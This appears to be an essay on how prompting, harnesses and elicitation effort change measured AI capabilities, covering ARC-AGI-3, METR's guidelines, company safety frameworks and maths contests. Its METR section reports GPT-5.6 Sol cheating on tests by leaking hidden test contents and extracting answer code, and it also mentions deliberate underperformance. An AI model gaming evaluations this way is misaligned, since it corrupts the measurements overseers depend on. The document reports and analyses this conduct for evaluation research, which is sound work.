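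In July 2026, OpenAI complained that the official harness was making its models look worse. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but it already uses both settings in its own products, and neither contains any information about the games.

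When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on a set of games that it doesn't publish. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

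| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. Changing the harness added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Runs with the Provider Adapter were also cheaper at every effort level. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,000 with it and $26,000 without it.

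ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The interface contains all the information needed to solve each game, and the model has to decide what is worth writing down. ARC Prize believes a future AI with general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions. If each company supplied its own memory features, comparing two models would also mean comparing those features.

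Journalists soon made that mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for people and models, so that nobody gets extra information or strategy, but the Standard harness still puts them in different positions. It lets a model keep notes, while the human testers had no scratch pad. But people don't forget their plans after every move. Preserving a model's reasoning seems closer to letting a person keep her memory than to telling her how to win.

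So 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with another company's model. The Provider Adapter result is better evidence of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar games at all, since no person told Astra anything about them.

### What novices got from models in a laboratory

Sceptics are also right that what ordinary people get from a model is worth measuring for its own sake. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five biology tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models.

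Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with access and 12% without, so they had expected the models to help far more and the tasks to be easier.

The trial had only nine successes, too few to show that the models were useless. If access to the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the data also fit a small harm.

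Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for a model to analyse. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, participants who used the models more weren't clearly more likely to succeed.

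Hong and colleagues think that using a model well may take more prompting skill than the participants had. They also suggest that novices struggle to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. The trial had no group with expert prompters, so we can't tell from it how much of the shortfall was due to prompting. Even if an expert later got excellent help from the same models, the 5.2% would still be a correct measurement of what these novices achieved. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

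### Whose work is a prompted success?

Kinds of help differ in how much of the tested skill they replace. Asking about that is more useful than arguing over whether a model had help at all, as prompters and sceptics often do. The table ranks six kinds of help from least to most objectionable, using the ferry task as the example.

| Kind of help | In the ferry task | What a correct answer still shows |
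|---|---|---|
| Clearer format | "Give the wait in minutes." | The model can solve the problem |
| More budget or memory | Room to write out every departure | It can solve the problem, given the space |
| Worked examples | A different timetable, with its solution | It can apply a method to new numbers |
| A stated algorithm | "List departures until one is after her arrival, then subtract." | It can follow instructions |
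| A hint on the instance | "A boat leaves at 13:10." | It can subtract |
| Selection by someone who knows the answer | The tester picks out the reply that says 5 | The right answer was among its replies |

The order depends partly on what the test is for. Giving the model an algorithm spoils a test of whether it can find a method, but is fair in a test of whether it can carry out a long procedure without mistakes. Worked examples also vary in how much they help. Corrêa and colleagues included two in their prompt, but took them from other types of planning problem so the model couldn't copy the solution with new names. They also added a checklist of common pitfalls, which is more help than a clear format but much less than an algorithm.

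Adding a single sentence can move a prompt several rows down the table. In *Retroactively Validated Hype*, the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses trick questions that the economist Gary Smith had written about. In one, somebody told OpenAI's o1 model about a new kind of chess in which bishops and knights swap both their starting squares and the way they move. This is ordinary chess with two pieces renamed, but the model didn't notice and praised the "fresh layer of complexity". Gelman wondered whether it would have done better if someone had told it to focus on the question and added that the pieces "are just being re-labeled". Telling a model to focus is fair, since a teacher might say it to a whole class. Telling it that the pieces are re-labeled gives away the only thing it had to notice.

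A commenter on the post reported that a newer OpenAI model spotted the trick immediately. Another found that Gemini 3 failed in its fast mode but corrected its answer when asked again with its thinking mode on. But by then the puzzle and its answer were online.

Selection comes last because the person doing it may supply only the answer. But if the model selects, as in a pipeline for olympiad mathematics in which a model checks and revises its own proofs, it deserves the credit for choosing well because no person with the answer takes part.

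The same applies when a model writes its own tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize accurately describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but Astra made these tools itself. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when agents improve their own harness as they play. The researchers also ran a version with a fixed harness, to separate this effect from the benefit of having more attempts. The system's designers still deserve some credit, but they didn't supply the solutions to the games.

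### Tests for solution leakage

Prompters and sceptics can test a prompt for solution leakage in at least three ways, so they don't have to settle these cases by argument.

The simplest test is to fix the prompt and run it on fresh instances. A prompt that mentions the 13:10 boat won't help a passenger on another route. ARC Prize's harness of recorded human moves gets 100% on the public games but would fail on an unrecorded one. ARC Prize therefore recognises only scores on hidden tasks as verified, and the A::B challenge, a prize contest for prompts, used randomly generated problems. Fresh instances can also reveal leakage through training. In an example from Fodor, GPT-4 answered 65% of a benchmark's published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones.

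A drop in score on new tasks is hard to interpret unless they are as difficult as the old ones, and equal difficulty is hard to establish. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it described the public games as easier than the hidden ones. In its current testing policy, it describes them as harder than the hidden set used for the leaderboard, and it expects models to score higher on the hidden set. New instances of a task also won't reveal whether the prompt supplied the algorithm, since "list the departures, then subtract" works for any timetable.

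Researchers can remove or replace parts of the prompt to see which of them matter. If the score holds steady without the sentence about listing departures, the model didn't need it. If the score drops sharply, they can read the sentence and decide whether it stated the task more clearly or gave away the method. In one result that Fodor cites, training a Llama model to write out its reasoning raised its score on an arithmetic task from 79% to 95%. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler tokens, the score was still 94%. Fodor takes this as a sign that the reasoning wasn't genuine. It also means that the content of the reasoning contributed almost nothing to the improvement, so the extra tokens helped mainly by letting the model do more computation.

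Researchers can also give the same prompt to a much weaker model. If the weaker model now passes too, the prompt is probably supplying much of the solution. With Corrêa and colleagues' prompt, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so the examples and the checklist didn't contain the solutions.

Other scaffolds do help weak models catch up. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes one built around PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. On the PlanBench tests, the scaffold raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 74.7% to 89.7%. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it. Someone who saw only the scores with the scaffold would think these models were much closer in unaided planning ability than they are.

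Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, draws the opposite lesson from a similar result. It says that its harness took Claude Opus 5 to 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, against an official score of 30.16%, and that the difference shows how much of a model's intelligence goes unused without a harness. That may be partly right, but it is a vendor's claim about its own product, and ARC Prize says that unverified community scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the public games. To find out how much the harness contributes, Strands could run it with a far weaker model and on games its developers have never seen.

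This test can miss leakage as well. A very weak model may fail because it can't subtract, even with the 13:10 boat in its prompt. The test also can't distinguish leakage from fair help that is useful to every model, such as memory. A suspicious result is a reason to look more closely at the prompt, which may still be fair.

### People get help too

Prompters can reasonably reply that nobody tests people without help. Students get instructions, practice questions and scratch paper, and the people in the nested-sentence experiment had training and feedback. ARC Prize gave its human testers no scratch pad, but it paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to concentrate. Many had presumably played video games before.

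People aren't perfectly robust either. *Deflating Deflationism* mentions the "Moses illusion". When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. We don't conclude that they are ignorant of the story. The paper argues that some failures of language models may be similar.

This weakens the demand that a model succeed under every wording, since people would fail that test too. It doesn't excuse a model whose answers to ordinary questions change whenever someone rephrases them. People do much better on the Ark question once they stop to check it. Researchers can test whether a model does the same by asking it to look for false assumptions, as long as they also ask this about sensible questions.

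The reply doesn't justify every kind of help either. An examiner writes the instructions before the exam and gives everyone the same ones. A prompter who writes one prompt in advance and uses it for every question gives the model roughly the same help. But a prompter who knows the answers and rewrites the prompt after each mistake is more like a tutor sitting next to the student during the exam, and no school would accept a grade earned that way.

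## The view that a safety test must find the most a model can do

Safety evaluators have a reason to let experts work on the prompt. Some models might help with a cyberattack only after an expert has spent a week on the prompt. A criminal may be able to hire such an expert, so the evaluator wants to discover the ability first. A safety test therefore aims for an upper estimate of what anyone could get from the model. The prompt still mustn't leak the solution, since a criminal who already had the plan of the attack wouldn't need much help.

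### Why a missed capability costs more than an overstated one

When evaluators overstate a model's abilities, the developer may delay its release or restrict what people can do with it. That costs money and keeps a useful product from its users, but further tests can correct the mistake. If they instead miss a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it can't take them back, because anyone could have copied them.

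Suppose that missing a dangerous ability does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and let p be the probability that the model has the ability. Treating the model as safe has an expected harm of 99p, and treating it as dangerous has one of 1 − p. These are equal when p is 1%, so caution does less expected harm whenever p is higher. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. The ratio of 99 is invented, but any large ratio has a similar effect. A developer about to release the model shouldn't be satisfied with failed attempts that leave a 5% chance of the ability, even if the readers of an academic paper might be.

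A false alarm also needn't be very expensive. In a protocol for testing whether models can act dangerously on their own, METR recommends very cautious thresholds, partly because a developer whose model crosses one can often pause and run better tests before adopting costly safeguards.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) follows this logic. It reported in August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on the unreleased Astra, that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the critical level needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI did not claim to have shown that Astra had these capabilities. The argument that underestimating a model does more harm than overestimating it is about how to act under uncertainty. Reading "cannot rule out" as "can" is the same kind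 of mistake as treating one failed test as proof of inability.

In guidelines from March 2024, METR gives three more specific reasons to look for the most a model can do. First, people who steal a model, download it or work for its developer can train it further. Second, even if nobody can do that, many people will try many approaches on a widely used model, and it's hard to put a limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve. Third, a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of its underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

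### METR's procedure, step by step

METR's guidelines don't require evaluators to find the literal maximum a model can do. METR wants to know what people could plausibly get from a model with a moderate amount of extra work, but it doesn't want evaluators to have to do all of that work themselves. It therefore separates failures that are easy to fix from those that are hard to fix, and lets evaluators assume that somebody will fix the easy ones.

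Evaluators begin with basic elicitation, which includes giving the model some further training to follow instructions and use tools properly, and running it with the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands on a computer and see the results, and manage tasks too long to fit in its context (the text it can take in at once). METR also expects the model to handle these basics about as well as earlier models did. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, evaluators should use the one that performs best.

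They then read the failed runs on the development set, the tasks on which they may tune prompts and scaffolds, and sort the failures into three kinds. A spurious failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability, and a small fix removes it on practically every task. A real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but it may hurt performance on other tasks.

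In an invented example, a model has to use the ferry company's website to plan deliveries to six islands. It fails in three separate runs:

| What goes wrong | Category | Reason | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says it can't use the internet, although it has a browser | Spurious | A general reminder about its tools would help on any task | Repair it or count the run as a success |
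| It forgets the boat's weight limit, which it read at the start | Real | Using earlier information is a skill with no obvious quick fix | Leave it as a failure |
| It checks each departure so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Tradeoff | Less checking would help here but cause mistakes elsewhere | Repair it, or leave whatever remains after a serious attempt to fix it in tuning |

A "real" failure is one that the evaluators don't know how to fix. METR says that it may come from a limit of the model or from a scaffold that isn't good enough, so it doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

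To recognise a spurious failure, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it, and whether the model keeps going wrong in the same direction. One sentence in the prompt may correct a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but it won't help if the model underestimates the difficulty of some tasks and overestimates that of others. METR lists a browser's inability to display one particular web page as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because the repair may help only with that page.

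Evaluators work on the development set in rounds. They must fix every spurious failure, and they reduce the others with further training or a better scaffold. They can stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure, or after the five most important causes if fixing those only reveals new types.

The model then attempts the test set, which contains tasks the evaluators haven't used for tuning. If a failure is spurious, they may still fix the problem and run the task again, correct the error by hand and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. The same goes for any other type of failure they decided during tuning to patch. They count all remaining failures as failures.

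METR's companion protocol sets the computing budget for these runs at no less than twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. For eight hours of work by an engineer who charges $100 an hour, that is at least $1,600. If a developer needs 95% confidence that its model is below a danger threshold, and the uncertainty range still includes the threshold, the protocol requires the developer to run the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold.

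After scoring, evaluators look for signs that the result is misleading. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that they fitted the scaffold too closely to the development tasks. METR recommends trying a less specialised version to see whether the tuning hurt performance on the test set. Frequent failures on easy tasks may indicate poor elicitation. On a task marked out of ten, scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 across six runs may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that a tool sometimes crashes. METR also wants evaluators to try the whole procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4, and suggests checking it on a model with deliberately hidden abilities.

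A third party can review the work by reading the transcripts of the test runs. Each failed run needs an explanation, and the reviewer checks that the evaluators had a legitimate reason to accept the failure, such as having tried and failed to fix the same problem during tuning.

Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy approach that would predictably improve the score by a large amount, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. They don't have to rule out that another team could find such an improvement within a week by trying 100 strategies. Ideally, METR adds, a second team should then try to beat the score.

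METR hadn't yet run a full evaluation with this method when it published the guidelines. It also hadn't tested whether the three categories are natural groups or whether failures in them behave as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### What METR does now

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), access to the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. METR used a ReAct harness, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and tried to estimate Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

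The main difficulty was false successes. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on this harness. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally marks such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes put the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

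Marking a cheating run as a failure treats Sol as unable to do the task honestly, although it may have found an easier way. Marking it as a success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, basing this instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

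Even with perfect elicitation, a test can't measure abilities beyond its hardest tasks. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. If a model completes every task, evaluators learn that its limit is above the hardest task, but not how far above.

### The standards in force in 2026

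The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a standard for elicitation. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

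The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The methods must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk of "model deception during model evaluations". Its examples are prompt engineering, further training, and changes to rate limits, tools, scaffolding and the computing power available during the test. Developers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also "match the expected use context", for example by giving the model the tools that customers would use with it.

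The chapter also says that evaluators should have suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the score, which METR would call spurious failures. The chapter considers a period of at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

The leading companies also have their own frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its current version in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's framework is a year older, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that it remained the foundation of the company's approach, and the company applied it to Astra in August. The table sets these beside METR's guidelines and the UK AI Security Institute's advice:

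| Source | Assumed user | Effort required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anyone who might prompt, modify or steal the model | Repair spurious failures and work on at least the five main causes of the rest | A third party can read the transcripts |
| European Commission | The attackers in each risk scenario, and expected customers | State-of-the-art elicitation | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions |
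| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; for new weapons, a well-funded team | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; outside reviewers in some cases |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic training; at a higher threshold, experts | Enough to measure the "full extent" of capabilities | An internal advisory group, company leaders and a board committee |
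| Google DeepMind | People who build systems on the model and may try harder than Google | "Appropriate" scaffolding and computing power, with a safety buffer | Internal decision-makers; outsiders where appropriate |
| UK AI Security Institute | A range, from people with few resources to well-funded groups | Tests at several token budgets | The institute tests models but has no regulation to enforce |

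The users named for Anthropic and OpenAI come from their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Even when the concern is misuse by novices, testers shouldn't prompt like novices, because a novice can copy a prompt or scaffold that an expert has published. The Code avoids this mistake by requiring testers to use state-of-the-art elicitation as well as to match the attacker's skill.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. To compensate, it sets alert thresholds meant to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. For AI research, however, it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than Google does, so it can also use Google's own progress in speeding up that research as evidence.

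OpenAI aims to measure the "full extent" of a model's capabilities, but its Preparedness Framework, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but OpenAI needs a margin or some other evidence to conclude that it hasn't. For models that deliberately underperform, the framework calls for elicitation that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate.

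Words such as "significant" and "appropriate" give companies a lot of discretion. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet give very specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. An October 2024 review in the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026) found that some evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, where testers draw several answers and keep the best. Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated the models' abilities was low. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation.

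Companies also differ in what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' reports on their models with the Code's standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described some elicitation. Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI reported 12 attempts at hacking challenges but didn't specify which evaluations had used further training, scaffolding or special prompts. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done elicitation without reporting it, but outsiders can't tell how far to trust a low score if they don't know what was tried.

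The Code gives outsiders a stronger role than any of the companies' frameworks does, since it generally requires independent evaluators to test the model themselves. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already judged safe. It can also skip this if it searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty.

Anthropic must obtain outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review. The reviewers comment on the report's evidence and reasoning but don't have to repeat the tests. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee. Frontier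 Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Outside testers aren't always fully independent either. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

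### Effort without a limit

An instruction to find the most a model can do has the same problem as Branwen's rule, because the search for a better prompt never ends. If the model is stolen, that search may go on for years. METR therefore asks instead whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. METR designed the companion protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month.

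This is much easier to follow, but it still depends on judgement. An evaluator who counts all misuse of tools as one cause of failure has four more causes to address, while one who divides it into five may be able to stop after working only on tools. The final declaration also depends on what the evaluators know, because a team that hasn't kept up with new techniques can honestly say it knows of no easy improvement.

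A safety margin can make up for some of the effort that evaluators leave out, but they have to decide how large it should be. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer that allowed for a sixfold increase in scale. In the October 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one area weren't explicitly designed to establish this buffer. It said that existing techniques couldn't make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

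Because of these problems, evaluators who report that they found no dangerous capability need to include the budget, the tools, the number of attempts and the margin, so that readers can tell whether the testing took a month of serious work or an afternoon. The problems don't justify going back to one prompt and one attempt.

### When repairs raise the score too far

Counting a run spoiled by a bug as a success can overstate what a model can do. Suppose a delivery task has three stages, and a bug cuts off the instructions in the first stage. Without the bug, the model would always pass the first stage and have a 60% chance of passing each of the other two. If evaluators fix the bug and run the task many times, the model will succeed in about 36% of runs (0.6 × 0.6). If they instead count every spoiled run as a success, the measured success rate for those runs will be 100%. METR's guidelines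 permit both approaches.

Counting repaired runs as successes can have a large effect on an overall score. METR's 2024 protocol groups tasks into levels, each with tasks about four times as long as those in the level below. It adds up the average success rates for all the levels to get L, then calculates a time horizon of 4^L ÷ 60 hours. In one of its examples, a model has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and 0 on the longest tasks, so L is 3.34 and the horizon is 1.7 hours. If evaluators counted enough repaired runs as successes to raise the 0.5 to 1, the horizon would double to 3.4 hours.

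The guidelines make it harder to throw out a suspicious success. Evaluators should change a task and run it again only if the code has a clear bug or if people now find the task much easier than before. If they suspect that the model memorised a solution, they need specific evidence, such as long passages copied word for word, rather than just a surprisingly high score.

METR chose these rules because a developer that wants its model to look harmless would be tempted to explain away the model's successes. The rules favor a high estimate of what the model can do, which makes sense when missing a danger is the worse mistake. A developer advertising its model should instead have to rerun every repaired task before claiming a success.

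## How much better elicitation has changed measured results

METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to raise a model's score by a large amount. An honest team can still be wrong, and the best way to find out is for another team to try raising the score. In the most useful cases, people tested the same model on the same tasks in two ways, so a better model can't explain the higher score.

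### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the 2025 problems soon after the contest, before solutions could have entered their training data.

For each problem, each model wrote 32 proofs and then judged them itself in a knockout tournament, comparing two at a time. The researchers did this four times per problem. Two human judges independently marked each winning proof without knowing which model had written it. GPT-5 came first with an average of 16 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal. One judge looked at some of the proofs from before the tournament and guessed that without this selection the models would have scored below 10%.

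Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, got far more out of three of the models. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. The model writes several solutions. The prompt warns that a correct answer with faulty reasoning counts as a failure, and asks for partial results if the model can't find a full proof.
2. The model reviews and improves its work. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of thinking per request and almost always ran out in step 1, so this step gives it a second allowance.
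3. The same model, with a new prompt, acts as a strict grader. It lists critical errors, which break the proof, and gaps in the justification.
4. The model reviews this list, to catch complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution and sends it back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps having serious faults.

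The pipeline can repair a mistake in a proof, but a tournament can only choose among the proofs it receives, so if all 32 contain a mistake, the winner does too.

| Model | MathArena's best of 32 | Huang and Yang's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok 4 | 11.9% | 5 of 6 problems |

Huang and Yang give MathArena's score for Grok 4 as 21.4%, but Balunovic and colleagues report 5 points out of 42, or 11.9%. Huang and Yang also put their own accuracy at about 85.7%, although five complete solutions out of six is 83.3%. At 83.3%, the pipeline's score is higher than MathArena's by 45 percentage points for GPT-5, 52 for Gemini and 71 for Grok. Grok's answers in MathArena's test often had no explanation, so part of its improvement may come just from a prompt that requires a full proof.

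These differences probably overstate the effect of the pipeline. MathArena averaged four runs, whereas Huang and Yang counted the problems for which the pipeline produced a solution they considered rigorous. They name no outside graders for the olympiad, though they published the proofs in full so anyone can check them. Google DeepMind (2025) had the olympiad's own graders mark the proofs from its advanced version of Gemini.

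The pipeline also used a lot of computation, but Huang and Yang don't give a total. For problem 3, it began with 20 solutions. If each used its full thinking allowance twice, that would be about 1.3 million tokens before any checking. MathArena's method was expensive too, at about $108 for each of Gemini's runs through the six problems, or $18 per submitted proof. Without the pipeline's total, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using more computation and how much from using it on repairs.

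### Two hints and two zeros

Another weakness in the first version of Huang and Yang's paper was that the prompts for two problems suggested a method. For problem 1 they added the sentence "Let us try to solve the problem by induction." For problem 2 they suggested analytic geometry, which means solving a geometry problem with coordinates and algebra. They argued that these are standard methods and that a larger system would have assigned a copy of the model to try each. That may be so, but here a person had picked a method that works, so the model didn't have to try methods that don't.

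Huang and Yang later removed the two sentences and changed nothing else. Gemini still solved both problems without these hints, but used more computation. Grok 4 and GPT-5 also solved the same five problems when Huang and Yang ran the pipeline on them without hints. In a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google said it had added "general hints and tips" on olympiad problems to the instructions for its own olympiad entry.

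Problem 2 shows that a score of zero can be misleading. In MathArena's test, Gemini and GPT-5 averaged 0.0 points on it, even with 32 proofs to choose from. Huang and Yang call it the easiest problem of the year for an AI. With the hint, Gemini's first attempt was right except for some small calculation errors, which the grading step caught.

All six models also averaged 0.0 on problem 6, and the pipeline didn't help there. Gemini's attempted proof relied on a false claim about where tiles could lie on a grid. Nobody could have told from MathArena's scores alone which of these two zeros better elicitation would remove.

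### The same pipeline on a university contest

A better test soon followed with the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students that also requires full proofs. It took place after Huang and Yang had published their code, so they couldn't have adjusted the pipeline to its problems. MathArena itself ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

According to Huang and Yang, Gemini scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the pipeline. Those scores would have ranked 92nd and 3rd among the 434 human contestants.

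This removes the doubts about hints and about researchers grading their own results, but the difference in computation remains, since a model that writes, checks and rewrites a proof does much more computation than one that answers once. Even so, an evaluator who had reported only the 57.7% would have underestimated what people could get from Gemini 2.5 Pro with free code by at least 37 points.

Some people had expected improvements like this. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* recalls that no model did well at first on the American olympiad in March 2025. It also recalls an assessment by the same writer at the time, that models such as o3-mini already had much of the "raw material" for many of the problems and that minor improvements could probably enable them to solve those problems. The article sees the later success of Google's Deep Think, a system built on Gemini, as fulfilling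 that potential. However, Deep Think isn't the same model with a better prompt, so its success is weaker evidence about elicitation than the university contest.

### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 of his conjectures into a benchmark for the research group Epoch AI. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, picked ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the score doesn't depend on a human grader.

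Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra accidentally got nearly twice its intended budget in this run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by discarding any solution that had cost more than $300, which removed a $405 disproof of problem 1. The larger budget had therefore raised the number of conjectures Astra solved from two to three.

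The comparison isn't perfect, because Astra could see a display of its remaining budget. When it had really spent $300, the display still showed about $140 left, and Astra might have worked differently if the display had shown the true limit.

Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and various changes to the software around the model. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once:

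| Problem | In the benchmark run | Successful attempts in total | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Solved for $218 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Solved for $247 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Solved for $405, over the limit | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Not solved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Not solved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

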